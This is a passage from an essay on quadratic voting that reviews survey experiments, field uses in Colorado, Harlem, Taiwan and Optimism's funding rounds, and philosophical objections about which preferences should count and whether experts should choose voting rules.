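The minorities in these simulations were also large. Nearly all the minority victories came on immigration and bilingual education, where the two sides were close in number. On bilingual education, the quadratic group favoured the proposition by 159 people to 139, and supporters put far more points on it than opponents did. A minority victory there would usually have raised welfare only when the random draw left supporters slightly outnumbered. Casella and Sanchez had tested ten propositions on a separate sample of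 94 people and chosen ones that were unlikely to end in a landslide. The results provide little evidence about how a group that makes up 10 or 20 percent of voters would fare.

People who do paid tasks on Mechanical Turk are not a representative sample of Californians. The simulations also treat each person's preferences as independent of everyone else's, which leaves out unions, churches and campaigns that tell their members where to put their votes.

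### Quadratic ballots and rating scales

Other researchers have tested whether quadratic ballots measure intensity of preference better than ordinary surveys. Those surveys usually use a Likert scale, on which people choose an answer between, for example, "very strongly against" and "very strongly in favor". Because the scale doesn't limit how many strong answers people can give, many give them on almost every question.

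In *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues surveyed registered American voters in February 2016 about ten policies, including background checks for gun buyers, a national abortion ban and a higher minimum wage. About 1,100 people answered on a seven-point scale, a similar number spent 100 credits each on a quadratic ballot, and a third group did both. The company Collective Decision Engines designed the surveys.

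People spent about 30 seconds longer on the quadratic ballot and changed their answers about five times, compared with once on the scale. They also gave fewer extreme answers. In the group that did both, 13 percent chose the strongest rating on at least eight of the ten issues, but only 7 percent cast three or more votes on that many. Quarfoot and colleagues describe this as moderation and suggest that Americans may be less divided than they appear from ratings. But the budget forces much of the change, because nobody with 100 credits can cast four votes on more than six issues, however strongly they feel about all ten.

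Better evidence comes from Quarfoot and colleagues, who asked people which issues they wanted more information about so that they could act on them or influence policy. The answer was yes in 42 percent of cases where people gave an issue the strongest favourable rating, and in 43 percent of cases where they cast three or more votes for it. But the quadratic ballot also showed differences among these strong supporters, as people who cast three votes were less likely to want information than those who cast four or more. Ticking a box to ask for information is still a weak sign that someone will act.

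In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten set a harder test with a representative sample of Americans and ten issues. One group rated how strongly it supported or opposed each proposal, a second also rated each issue's personal importance, and a third used a quadratic ballot with 100 credits. Everyone could then act on their opinions, for example by donating to a group campaigning for gun control or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. Ratings of support or opposition alone predicted these actions reasonably well. Adding the question about importance improved the predictions somewhat, and the quadratic ballot gave the most consistent improvement. One important difference seems to be that the quadratic ballot separated people who would have chosen the same answer on a rating scale.

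*I Can Show What I Really Like* (Cheng et al., 2021) compared quadratic surveys and rating surveys with donations in two experiments, one about charities and the other about what people value when they watch videos online. According to a summary by the researchers' group, the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), participants filled in one of the surveys and then said how much of a $35 prize they would give to each option if they won. Answers on the quadratic survey matched the donations significantly better than ratings did. Medium and large budgets of credits worked better than small ones. This may be another reason to treat the Californian result with caution, because the four coloured ballots amounted to a budget of about four credits.

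Quadratic surveys have drawbacks too. Quarfoot and colleagues found that people rated the experience slightly lower than the scale, at 7.9 out of 10 compared with 8.5, and some complained that the credit limit kept them from saying how they felt. Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on an issue, probably because some spent a leftover credit on an issue they felt neutral about. A first vote takes only one credit, so if many indifferent people did this in a real election, they could outweigh a smaller group that spent many more credits on each additional vote. The mental effort has also held back the use of these surveys. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Organize, Then Vote*, designed an interface that lets people sort the options before they spend credits.

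Nothing in these surveys depended on which side got more votes, so respondents had no reason to move credits towards close contests, vote against what they wanted, or arrange trades with friends. The surveys are good evidence that people can use credits to show which issues matter most to them, but they don't show that people would do so in an election that others were trying to win.

Better information about how strongly people feel may not change what politicians do. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias randomly assigned suburbs in the Gabba Ward of Brisbane, Australia, to a quadratic or a Likert survey on ten local issues. They sent each city councillor a summary of either the quadratic or the Likert results and then tracked the councillors' votes. Councillors tended to vote in line with residents' preferences,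 and the link was about equally strong for both surveys, with slopes of 0.74 for the quadratic survey and 0.71 for the Likert survey. Bassetti and colleagues call the trial exploratory. With only about 25 councillors, it could have missed a modest effect. Councillors may also have followed their party or distrusted the surveys.

### Legislators, hackathons and city residents

The best-known political use was in Colorado. In April 2019, Democrats in the state's House of Representatives had more spending bills than money to pay for them, and every member had a reason to call their own bill the most important. Chris Hansen, an economist who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, arranged a quadratic vote to find out which bills the caucus most wanted. According to Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019), each member had 100 tokens to spend on votes at quadratic prices.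 The members chose among 107 bills, and the Equal Pay for Equal Work Act came first with 60 votes and became law that year.

The vote guided the caucus but did not bind it, so nobody can say which bills would have received money without it. Republicans, the legislature's minority, did not take part, so the vote could strengthen groups with intense preferences only among Democrats.

Two years later, Hansen joined a panel that RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting at Work* (2021) advertised as covering current use of the method in Colorado's government. But according to Gitcoin's page on quadratic voting, a court ruled in January 2024 that the anonymous ballots conflicted with the state's open meetings law. Secrecy makes vote trading harder to enforce, but it also prevents citizens from seeing how their representatives spent their credits. A legislature therefore has less freedom than an ordinary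 electorate to use secret ballots, the main defence against collusion.

In Brazil, the city council of Gramado has used quadratic voting to set its priorities for the year and to agree on tax amendments. The council is a small group whose members know each other, while the theory for the version in which voters pay money works best with large numbers of voters.

Taiwan has used quadratic voting in its Presidential Hackathon, an annual government competition for civic technology projects, such as software that improves public services. Judges and citizens spread their credits over the competing teams on Join, the government's online participation platform. Gitcoin, which promotes quadratic methods, says this replaced judging methods that were prone to consensus bias. Losing teams only go without the award, so the stakes are lower than in a referendum, where the losing side has to live under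 a law it opposed.

Residents of Harlem, New York, used quadratic voting in spring 2023 to rank twelve proposals for public spending in the city council's District 9. RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl founded to promote such ideas, ran the poll with the company Secure Internet Voting and the district's council member, Kristin Richardson Jordan. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* calls it, to the organisers' knowledge, the first online quadratic vote that an American public official had opened to a whole constituency.

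A $1 million affordable housing project came first with 136 votes, followed by a $275,000 playground with 119. A community centre came last with 66. The proposals received 1,087 votes in total. RadicalxChange does not say how many people voted, but if each spent 100 credits, there were between about 30 and 110 voters in a district of roughly 170,000 residents. The poll was meant to inform the council member, and RadicalxChange doesn't report whether any project received money because of it.

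To vote, residents had to register online, appear on the electoral roll and wait for a letter containing a code. The organisers could not match 20 percent of registrants to the roll. About 18 percent of voters left credits unspent despite a warning before they submitted their ballots, and RadicalxChange thought this suggested that some had not understood the system. It concluded that the results of any new voting method may be unrepresentative until the whole public understands it. Four-fifths of voters said they were satisfied, but this figure excludes people who gave up before voting.

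### Optimism's change of rule

The largest sums are in cryptocurrency. Optimism is a blockchain network built on top of Ethereum, and its governing organisation, the Optimism Collective, pays projects after they have proved useful. Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025) report in *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* that the collective distributed more than $100 million in its first four rounds and set aside another $1.3 billion for later ones. The collective chooses the voters, known as badgeholders, which avoids the problem of duplicate accounts. Each badgeholder has equal power in dividing tokens among the projects.

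In the first round, a project's share of the money depended on the sum of the square roots of the tokens it received. In the second round, the collective switched to the average, so shares were proportional to total tokens. In the third, it used the median amount among voters who gave a project anything, and required a minimum number of voters and tokens. In the fourth, it also used medians and limited how much any one project could receive.

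These changes favour very different projects. Suppose nine voters each give 10 tokens to a widely used tool, while a tenth gives 90 tokens to a specialised one. The table shows how the rules would divide the money between the two projects.

| Rule | Widely used tool | Specialised tool |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (round 1) | 75% | 25% |
| Average (round 2) | 50% | 50% |
| Median of those who gave (round 3), no minimum number of voters | 10% | 90% |
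| Median of those who gave (round 3), at least two voters required | 100% | 0% |

A rule that counts every token equally, like cumulative voting on bills, gives an intense minority more influence than quadratic voting does. The badgeholders' tokens would otherwise have counted one for one, so taking the square root of each allocation helped projects with broad support against projects with a few devoted supporters.

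Briman and colleagues checked each rule for seven properties, including that voters cannot gain by misreporting their views and that voting never leaves a person worse off than not voting. The quadratic rule had two of the seven properties, the average adopted in the second round had five, the third-round rule had none and the fourth-round rule had one.

Some of the quadratic rule's failures depend on how people read the ballot. Briman and colleagues assume that a voter who splits tokens 80 to 20 between two projects wants the money split 80 to 20. If that person were the only voter, the quadratic rule would split it 67 to 33. To get 80 to 20, the voter would have to enter about 94 to 6. A voter who understands that each extra token given to a project adds less influence can make this adjustment, but one who treats the ballot as a proposed budget will get a more even split than intended.

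Briman and colleagues generated simulated ballots from a hidden "true" allocation, and the quadratic and average rules came closest to it. They instead recommend a median-based rule, which was the hardest to manipulate, though they say its practical advantage over Optimism's own median rules may be small. Optimism has also tried letting badgeholders vote on the criteria for judging projects instead of on the projects themselves.

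Briman and colleagues do not report why the collective gave up quadratic voting. They describe repeated revision as one of the collective's principles, and it replaced its second and third rules just as quickly. The change is therefore weak evidence that quadratic voting failed, but it shows that an organisation with a lot of money at stake and some enthusiasm for new voting rules did not find a reason to keep it.

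### Which groups won

None of these researchers or organisers identified the winners by race, income or party. The closest evidence comes from surveys and simulations, which had no real winners.

Quarfoot and colleagues recorded all three characteristics but analysed only party, and they compared average answers without working out which policies would have passed. On a rating scale, strong Democrats, weak Democrats and independents who lean Democratic often looked like three separate groups. Their averages were closer together on the quadratic ballot, and the same was true to a lesser extent of the three Republican groups. Weak partisans may therefore care about some issues nearly as much as strong partisans do. If so, strong partisans would lose some of the influence under quadratic voting that their more extreme ratings seem to give them.

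Political scientists have often found that people's opinions on a policy have little to do with whether they would benefit from it. Cavaillé and colleagues found the same when people rated policies, but the number of votes people bought on the quadratic ballot helped to distinguish those who would benefit directly from those whom the policy would not affect. If people voted this way in a binding election, quadratic voting would shift influence towards those with a personal stake. These could be low-paid workers when the question is the minimum wage, or the owners of large estates when it is inheritance tax.

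Casella and Sanchez measured how evenly victories were spread among individuals. For each person in a simulated election, they added up the points on the propositions that went that person's way, then calculated the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, for the whole electorate. In elections with at least one minority victory, quadratic voting reduced inequality compared with majority rule 67 percent of the time in the quadratic group and 85 percent of the time in the pooled data. The average reduction was 7 percent in the quadratic group and 12 percent in the pooled data. People who would have lost on the propositions they cared about most therefore won somewhat more often. Because the simulations kept each person's four opinions together, they include people who would have lost several times under majority rule.

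## Preferences that critics say should not count

Casella and Sanchez's simulations count it as a gain when people win on the propositions that matter most to them. If two voters gave the immigration proposition the same number of points, they counted equally, even if one wanted undocumented neighbours reported and the other feared for a relative. Quadratic voting also ignores people's reasons. Philosophers and economists had argued long before 2012 that some preferences should count for less, or for nothing. Most of them were criticising or repairing utilitarianism, but their objections matter more under a voting rule that gives more votes to people who care more.

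### Wishes about how other people live

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew the best-known distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, a short online entry, Dworkin called a preference personal if it is about what the person holding it does or gets, and external if it is about what other people do or get. He argued that a government that owes everyone equal consideration should count only personal preferences, because counting both amounts to counting some people twice.

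Dworkin illustrated this with a town that must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 30 swimmers would pay $50 each for the pool, and 40 theatregoers would pay $50 each for the theatre. Another 30 residents never swim but admire athletes, and would pay $20 each for them to get the pool. In the money version of quadratic voting, the pool wins by $2,100 to $2,000 if everyone thinks a vote has the same chance of mattering. If people could vote only on what they wanted for themselves, the admirers' $600 would not count and the theatre would win by $2,000 to $1,500.

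A group can lose much more by being unpopular. Suppose a town of 100 people votes on whether to close a small religious group's meeting hall. The group's five members would each pay $500 to keep the hall, and 65 other residents would each pay $50 to leave the group alone. The remaining 30 would each pay $250 to close it, eight because of noise and parking and 22 because they dislike the religion.

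| What counts | For closing | For keeping it open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 30 votes | 70 votes | Stays open |
| Everyone's willingness to pay (quadratic voting) | $7,500 | $5,750 | Closes |
| The same without the hostile preferences | $2,000 | $5,750 | Stays open |
| Personal preferences only | $2,000 | $2,500 | Stays open |

The third row follows the economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian whose essay appears in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*. Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everybody, so it has no reason to help anyone act on ill will. A person who holds such preferences still has their other wishes counted in full. *Repugnant Desires and the Two-Tier Conception of Utility* (2009) describes the problem he was trying to solve. A theory built on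 satisfying preferences must count satisfying even a vile preference as a gain. In *Laundering preferences* (2010), the political philosopher Robert Goodin uses the term "laundering" for the general practice of cleaning up preferences before adding them together.

Dworkin's test excludes kind preferences as well as malicious ones, which can be a serious loss. Suppose five pig farmers would pay $2,000 each to keep using narrow crates, and the other 95 residents would pay $150 each to ban them for the animals' sake. The ban passes by $14,250 to $10,000. If only personal preferences count, the farmers win by $10,000 to nothing, because pigs have no votes and anyone who votes for their sake has an external preference. Harsanyi's narrower test would still count the residents' sympathetic preferences.

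Defenders of quadratic voting can reply that majority rule counts hateful votes too. The strength of this reply depends on how widespread the hostility is. If 65 residents would pay $30 each to close the hall and 30 didn't care, majority rule would close it by 65 to 5, while quadratic voting would keep it open by $2,500 to $1,950. Quadratic voting therefore protects the group better when dislike is common but mild, while majority rule does so when, as in the table, a few people are intensely hostile and most are tolerant but only mildly interested.

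Posner and Weyl expect mild external preferences to be more common than strong ones. They argue that gay people care more about matters close to their everyday lives than the average voter cares about a moral or ideological position. If that is generally true, the price of votes by itself reduces the influence of external preferences, because people who hold them buy fewer votes each. But the claim is about averages, and someone who thinks a neighbour's religion endangers souls may care as much as the neighbour does.

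Dworkin thought individual rights were the practical remedy for external preferences, because rights forbid in advance the decisions that those preferences are most likely to cause. He did not propose sorting votes by motive. A vote against a prayer hall looks the same whether the voter objects to the parking or to the prayers, and many people object to both.

Dworkin also used the distinction to defend affirmative action in university admissions, an argument that DeBell examines in *Affirmative Action in Higher Education*. A law school that admits more Black students can justify the policy by its benefits to the profession and the public. In Dworkin's view, segregation could never be justified in this way, because its supposed benefits depended on white people's preferences about whom Black people should study with.

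### Wants that hardship has shrunk

People can also want too little because they have few options. The social theorist Jon Elster called this "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are not worth eating. In an essay also in Sen and Williams, he asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just decision if a lack of options has already shaped those wants. He distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from a deliberate decision to want less, such as a monk might make.

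Amartya Sen argued that people who have lived with deprivation for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small things and stop wishing for what seems impossible. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half the widowers but only about one widow in forty described their own health as ill or indifferent. Sen did not think the widows were healthier, and he concluded that what people report about their own condition is a poor guide to how they are doing.

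Quadratic voting counts how strongly people want things, and hardship can weaken those wants. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 voters live in a district without piped water, and the ballot has two issues, a water pipe and a street festival. Each voter has 100 credits. If the district's residents value the pipe at 4 and the festival at 3, each casts eight votes for the pipe, for a total of 480. The other 40 voters object to the cost and cast eight votes each against it, for a total of 320, so the pipe wins. But if the residents have got used to carrying water and value the pipe at only 1, each casts about 3.2 votes for it, and the pipe loses with a total of about 190.

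Under majority rule, the pipe wins by 60 to 40 in both cases, because people still vote for something they have almost stopped hoping for. The reply that every voting rule counts flawed preferences fails here, because hardship distorts a majority vote only if it changes which side people are on, but distorts a quadratic vote as soon as it weakens their wishes.

The credit version partly corrects for resignation, while the money version does not. People who are equally resigned about every issue still cast as many votes as anyone else, because only the proportions between issues matter. Credits do not help people who have given up on one thing in particular, as Elster's fox gave up on the grapes.

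Discounting or boosting such votes would mean deciding that the residents are mistaken about what they want, when some of them may really prefer the festival. A town can avoid that judgement by guaranteeing clean water to everybody and letting people vote on the rest. This fits Sen's approach of judging a society by what people are able to do and be, not by how content they say they are. The town would still have to agree on what the guarantee should include and who should pay for it.

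### Votes that state a judgement

Some votes express a judgment about what is true and right rather than a request. One person may vote against abortion because they believe it kills a child, and another may vote against a ban because they believe it would gravely wrong women. Suppose ten voters would each pay $1,000 for a ban and 90 would each pay $100 to prevent it. The ban wins by $10,000 to $9,000 because its supporters feel more strongly, but that gives nobody a reason to think they are right.

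Suppose 12 jurors use quadratic voting to decide a case, with credits to spread over several charges. On the most serious charge, eight have doubts and cast two votes each to acquit, while four feel certain and cast five votes each to convict. The jury convicts by 20 votes to 16. Hardly anyone would accept that verdict, because the jurors' task is to find out what happened, and their certainty is not evidence of it.

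Posner and Weyl recount how the Athenian Assembly, which decided by majority vote, condemned a group of generals to death for failing to rescue survivors after a naval victory. Later, persuaded that a storm had made the rescue impossible, it condemned the generals' accusers to death. The citizens were presumably sincere both times, and quadratic voting would have let the angriest of them cast more votes in each decision.

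In practice, interests and judgements are usually mixed. A woman who may need an abortion, or a father whose son would be sent to war, has a personal stake that a utilitarian wants to count. The ballot adds that stake to the convictions of people the decision will not affect. Majority rule mixes the two as well, as defenders of quadratic voting can point out, and no ballot could separate them. But majority rule has a separate justification when the question has a right answer. The Condorcet jury theorem shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right.

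Extra votes could improve on that if they went to people who know more. Benhaim and colleagues draw on a 1982 result by the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, which says that a voter who is right with probability q should ideally have a weight equal to the logarithm of q/(1 − q). By that formula, someone who is right 90 percent of the time should outweigh five people who are each right 60 percent of the time, but not six. Conviction would be a good substitute for this weight only if people's confidence matched their reliability. Quadratic voting also gives more votes to people who have more at stake, even if they don't know more.

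### When the price keeps the expert at home

Benhaim and colleagues found that quadratic voting can do worse than a constant price per vote in a model where everyone wants the right decision, voters buy whole votes, and a tie counts as the wrong decision.

Suppose an expert is right 90 percent of the time and a novice 60 percent, and that each would pay $10 for the right decision. If the novice has bought one vote, the expert needs two to win. Winning raises the chance of a right decision by 30 percentage points, which is worth $3 to the expert. At a constant price of $1 per vote, two votes cost $2, so the expert buys them. The novice's vote is then useless, so the novice withdraws and the expert decides alone. At the quadratic price, two votes cost $4, so the expert buys none and the novice decides.

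This result is only one of the possible equilibria under the quadratic price. If the expert is expected to vote, the novice has no reason to buy votes, and the expert decides for $1 under either price. Benhaim and colleagues prove that the quadratic price adds a worse equilibrium that the constant price rules out. The worse equilibrium exists when the value of the expert's better judgement lies between the constant and the quadratic cost of two votes, here between $2 and $4. They obtained the same result when a tie preserved the status quo and each option was equally likely to be right.

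With three voters, neither price does better than one person, one vote unless the best-informed voter is more reliable than the majority. If the three are right 90, 60 and 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 79 percent of the time, so letting the expert decide would be more accurate. If they are right 65, 60 and 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 67 percent of the time, which is more often than the best-informed voter.

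Charging for votes causes another problem in larger groups, because everyone who wants the right decision would rather somebody else paid for it. Suppose thousands of people are each right 60 percent of the time and would each pay $10 for the right decision. Once 13 people have bought one vote each for $1, nobody else has enough reason to buy one. The majority of those 13 is right about 77 percent of the time, whereas a majority of the whole population would almost always be right. This happens under either price, because both charge $1 for one vote. If people could buy tiny fractions of a vote, the quadratic price would deter fewer of them, because the first small fraction would cost almost nothing.

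Abstention is not always harmful. *Aggregating Information by Voting* explains that in an ordinary election a poorly informed citizen may do well to abstain and rely on better-informed people, much as one relies on a professional's advice. But citizens with moderate expertise keep voting even in very large elections. Benhaim and colleagues' example is troubling because the wrong person abstains, but they do not conclude that a constant price is always better, since the best rule depends on how both stakes and information are distributed.

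If a thousand people believe something because they read it in one newspaper, their votes contain one piece of evidence, not a thousand. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) proves that a group can still reach the best possible decision if voters who share a piece of evidence each withhold some of their voting rights, so that together they give it the right weight. This requires them to know who else received the evidence and to agree to coordinate. Under quadratic voting, a newspaper that stirred up its readers would instead lead them to cast more votes, giving its evidence more weight.

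The better-informed side can also be the wrong one. Liang's University of Chicago dissertation considers laws against corruption. These laws help taxpayers most and hurt corrupt officials most when corruption is widespread, and officials know more than taxpayers about how widespread it is. Suppose a bill would save each of 1,000 taxpayers $30 if corruption is widespread and $5 if it is rare. The taxpayers think both equally likely, so each votes as if $17.50 were at stake. Ten officials would each lose $2,000 if corruption is widespread and $300 if it is rare. Under quadratic voting, the bill passes by $17,500 to $3,000 if corruption is rare, but fails by $20,000 to $17,500 if it is widespread. Majority rule would pass it in both cases. The officials' wish to go on stealing is also the kind of preference that Harsanyi would exclude.

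For factual questions, a voting rule can collect preferences and beliefs separately. Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, designed a quadratic rule that combines people's preferences among projects with forecasts of how much each project would improve welfare. This is promising for questions such as whether a bypass will reduce traffic, because anyone can later compare the forecast with the traffic. It does not help with abortion, where no later event will show which side was right.

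### Zeal and expensive tastes

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon argued that the man's claim to other people's help with the monument is not as strong as his claim to their help in getting enough to eat, even though he wants the monument more. Under quadratic voting, he would cast more votes for the monument than for the food.

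Dworkin raised a related problem about people who cultivate expensive tastes. A society that aimed to make everyone equally satisfied would have to give more to a person who had taught himself to be miserable without fine claret. Suppose a town must choose between a playground and a court for real tennis, an old indoor game that needs a special building. Ninety residents would each pay $50 for the playground. Ten have become devoted to the game and would each pay $500 for the court, so the court wins by $5,000 to $4,500. If those ten had never taken up the game, they would have voted for the playground too. A movement that teaches its members to care intensely about its cause gains votes in the same way.

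In the money version of quadratic voting, the players pay very little to express their strong preference. If each thinks one vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the result, each buys a quarter of a vote for about 6 cents, and 90 people lose a playground worth $50 to each of them.

The reply is much stronger for the credit version. Dworkin proposed giving people equal resources and letting them bear the cost of their tastes, so that someone who wants claret gets less of other things. Equal credits do something similar. The ten players can cast at most 100 votes for the court, and if they do, they have no say on anything else. The other 90 residents can outvote them if each spends a little more than one of their 100 credits. A fanatic may feel a thousand times as strongly as a neighbour but never has more than ten votes, which ten people can cancel by spending one credit each.

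The credit version still favours single-issue voters, and it cannot distinguish a need from a hobby because ballots do not record why people care. Ten residents who need a ramp to enter the town hall would get the same 100 votes as the ten tennis players. Kendall and Carey refuse to let a preference win merely because it is intense, which is persuasive for the players but much less so for the people who need the ramp.

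### Who would do the filtering

Filtering votes by the reasons behind them requires someone to judge those reasons, which even well-informed judges find hard. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down part of the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal marriage benefits to same-sex couples, on the ground that it expressed animus. Posner and Weyl think the law reflected moral disapproval instead, and that the real basis of the ruling was probably that the law's burdens outweighed its advantages. An election official with millions of secret ballots would have much less evidence. If officials asked for reasons, opponents of the meeting hall would soon learn to hide their real ones and cite parking instead. An official who could discount hateful votes could also label the government's critics hateful and discount theirs.

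Rights avoid this difficulty because courts can apply many of them to the proposal itself, without examining voters' motives. A guarantee of religious freedom would bar a vote on closing the hall, whether people wanted it closed out of malice or piety. Posner and Weyl accept that courts would still have to enforce the rules under quadratic voting, and that their argument may not affect the view that judges should protect fundamental values. But they expect judicial review to become much less important.

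The laws Posner and Weyl find hardest are those that burden a minority without being aimed at it. Their examples include sanitation rules that interfere with religious rituals, police searches that reduce crime but fall mostly on minority men, and zoning that improves public spaces but drives out poor tenants. A right that protects a minority group's hall from closure may not protect it from a parking rule that forces it to close. Posner and Weyl argue that the right decision on such laws depends on how much each side gains and loses, which judges can only guess. Quadratic voting would give judges better information about these gains and losses, but the votes would also reflect any hostility behind them.

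Rights are much less useful for the other contested preferences. A guaranteed minimum can protect people who have learned to expect little, as with the water pipe. But on abortion, one side claims a right for the woman and the other a right for the unborn child, so a court that took the question off the ballot would itself be settling the dispute. Nobody's rights are at stake when a town builds a tennis court instead of a playground.

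Somebody also has to adopt the rights in the first place, as Posner and Weyl pointed out about same-sex marriage. If the town in the earlier example held a quadratic vote on whether to guarantee the religious group its hall, the same 30 people would again win by $7,500 to $5,750 and defeat the guarantee. To protect the group, the town would have to adopt the guarantee by some other rule, or before anyone cared so much about the hall.

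## Whether quadratic voting answers a political question in advance

A town that wants to guarantee a religious group its hall needs some rule for adopting the guarantee. Choosing a voting rule raises the same difficulty, because people need a rule to make that choice. Economists recommend quadratic voting because they consider it optimal. Critics object that this decides a question voters should have decided themselves.

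One objection to calling quadratic voting optimal is that a rule can be optimal only for some aim, such as making total welfare as large as possible. Citizens disagree about which aim their decisions should serve, and working out that disagreement is part of politics. On this view, a town that adopts a rule because experts have shown it to be optimal also adopts the experts' aim, which its citizens never chose.

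This objection is to recommending quadratic voting on the basis of the proofs, not to the proofs themselves. In the abstract of their 2018 article on voice credits, Lalley and Weyl hope to correct "the failure of existing democracies to incorporate intensity of preference and knowledge". Someone who thinks all citizens should have the same say, however strongly they feel, would not call this a failure.

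Economists still design optimal constitutions. In *Cloud Voting*, Gersbach and Kolleck (2026) propose letting turnout determine who makes the final decision on an issue, since high turnout can indicate that the issue matters. If parliament has little bias, their optimal rule lets parliament decide when turnout is below a threshold and lets citizens decide otherwise. If parliament is moderately biased, authority may switch more than once as turnout rises. Gersbach and Kolleck define authority to exclude political legitimacy and claim an improvement in welfare only within their model, so their claim leaves the political question open. The objection that a voting rule answers a political question in advance applies to anyone who drops these conditions and tells a country to adopt the rule.

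### Aims, electorates and credits

Suppose a town of 100 people has ten grants to hand out, each for a project in one neighbourhood. A project in North would give each of North's 60 residents 10 units of welfare. A project in East would give each of East's 30 residents 25 units, and a project in South, the poorest neighbourhood, would give each of South's 10 residents 50 units.

| Aim | Grants to North | Grants to East | Grants to South | Total welfare |
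|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what most voters want | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Make total welfare as large as possible | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7,500 |
| Give each neighbourhood its proportional share | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6,350 |
| Give priority to the worst off | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5,000 |

In the money version of quadratic voting, East wins all ten grants if a dollar is worth the same to everybody. With credits, North wins them all if residents spread their credits evenly. A utilitarian can show that the second row has the largest total welfare, but adding up welfare doesn't establish that the town should aim for the largest total. A resident of South can reject that aim without disputing the calculation.

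The town must also decide who votes. Suppose its 1,000 voters would each save $10 by closing a ferry, while 400 people across the river would each lose $40. If only the town votes, the ferry closes. If the people across the river can buy votes too, it stays open, because their losses total $16,000 and the town's savings total $10,000. Each result is efficient for those who voted, and Lalley and Weyl's theorem takes the list of voters as given.

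In the credit version, someone also issues the credits and decides how long they last. Suppose 20 of 100 voters care only about fishing rights, while the other 80 oppose those rights and spread 100 credits a year evenly over four issues. If credits expire every year, the 20 lose by 400 votes to 200. If credits carry over and the 20 save theirs for five years, each can cast about 22 votes, and they win by 447 to 400. The expiry rule therefore decides whether the 20 get fishing rights. Lalley and Weyl's result for credits assumes that society has already distributed them fairly by its own standards, so they leave that distribution to politics.

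The official who writes the ballot has a similar power, since adding a stadium to it can save a clinic.

### Whether intensity belongs in a vote at all

Casella and Sanchez favour voting rules that take account of how strongly people care, but they acknowledge a "fundamental prior question" about whether intensity is a legitimate consideration in collective decisions. Giving weight to intensity requires comparing it between people, a problem they say has no fully satisfactory answer. They add, citing Sen, that rigorous discussion of inequality also requires such comparisons. They agree with Dahl that "we must guess intelligently about such things".

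This is a good defence of making comparisons somewhere in public life. A finance ministry has to guess how much more a dollar matters to a poor family than to a rich one. But that doesn't mean the guess belongs in the voting rule, where it determines how much say each person has. The two co-owners in Laurence and Sher's example could agree about who cared more and still insist on an equal say.

Casella and Sanchez openly judged their Californian results by a utilitarian standard, but they also reported how evenly the victories were spread. A reader who cares more about an even spread can therefore use their data without accepting that standard.

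### Politics as education

The economist Tyler Cowen instead challenges the idea that voting should add up the preferences people already have. He did so in *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education*, a Marginal Revolution post that was an early response to Lalley and Weyl's draft. He thinks the goal of politics is to encourage better and more reasonable preferences and to build a lasting consensus, so the relevant question is which preferences and groups a voting rule will encourage to grow.

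Cowen wanted same-sex marriage to be legal everywhere in the United States, but feared the intense preferences of minorities more than he welcomed them. He argued that if minorities with intense preferences can buy votes, they will find it easier to recruit members and raise money, which could weaken democracy over time. He contrasted the United States with the Nordic democracies, where he saw subtle social pressures against extremism. He also asked whether Lalley and Weyl would have chosen the anti-abortion movement, instead of same-sex marriage, as their opening example.

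Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, all of whom vote. Under majority rule, its leaders can gain votes only by recruiting. In the money version, they can double their votes either by recruiting another 1,000 equally keen people or by making the present members care twice as much. Credits limit how many votes leaders can gain by the second method. A member who spends 25 of 100 credits on the cause casts five votes, and one who gives up every other concern and spends all 100 casts ten. After that, the movement can gain votes only by recruiting. Cowen's fear therefore applies most strongly to the money version. But the credit version still rewards leaders who persuade members to stop caring about anything else, which is close to the kind of politics he wanted to discourage.

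None of the surveys or trials of quadratic voting measured whether it changed what people wanted, so the fear that it does remains a conjecture. Leaders also inflame their supporters under majority rule, to get them to the polls. Cowen's own standard requires someone to decide which preferences are reasonable, and people disagree about that. He gave environmentalism as an example of a valuable movement that started small, and a rule that discourages intense minorities would presumably have discouraged it too.

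Cowen also argued that elections teach people which values have gained ground. People learn this by asking who won and why, so the answers have to be fairly simple. If 65 of 100 residents vote to close a clinic and it stays open by 350 votes to 325, the council would have to explain the result. It could simply say that the other 35 cared more, but the losers would have to accept that as a reason.

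Deliberative democrats hold that decisions gain their authority from discussion in which people give reasons and revise their views. They object that adding up existing preferences misses this, and spending credits does not supply reasons either. But most discussions have to end in a vote, and some deliberative democrats study arrangements that combine the two, such as citizens' panels held before a referendum. Quadratic voting could follow such a panel as easily as majority voting does, and it has one advantage there. A resident who learns at a meeting that closing the clinic would put a neighbour out of work can still vote to close it but spend fewer credits, whereas a resident with a single vote can only vote to close it, switch sides or abstain.

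### What Boston's schools suggest about expert design

Quadratic voting is a product of mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which people pursuing their own ends produce a result the designer has chosen. *The normative gap* (Hitzig, 2019) examines how economists used these methods to help redesign Boston's system for assigning children to public schools, in a city with a long history of conflict over segregation. Hitzig argues that mechanism design can put into effect an elaborate ideal theory of justice, meaning an account of what justice would require under much better conditions than the actual ones. What the design achieves then differs from what the policymakers wanted. Opponents may also find the policy harder to criticise, because a political choice now looks like a technical one.

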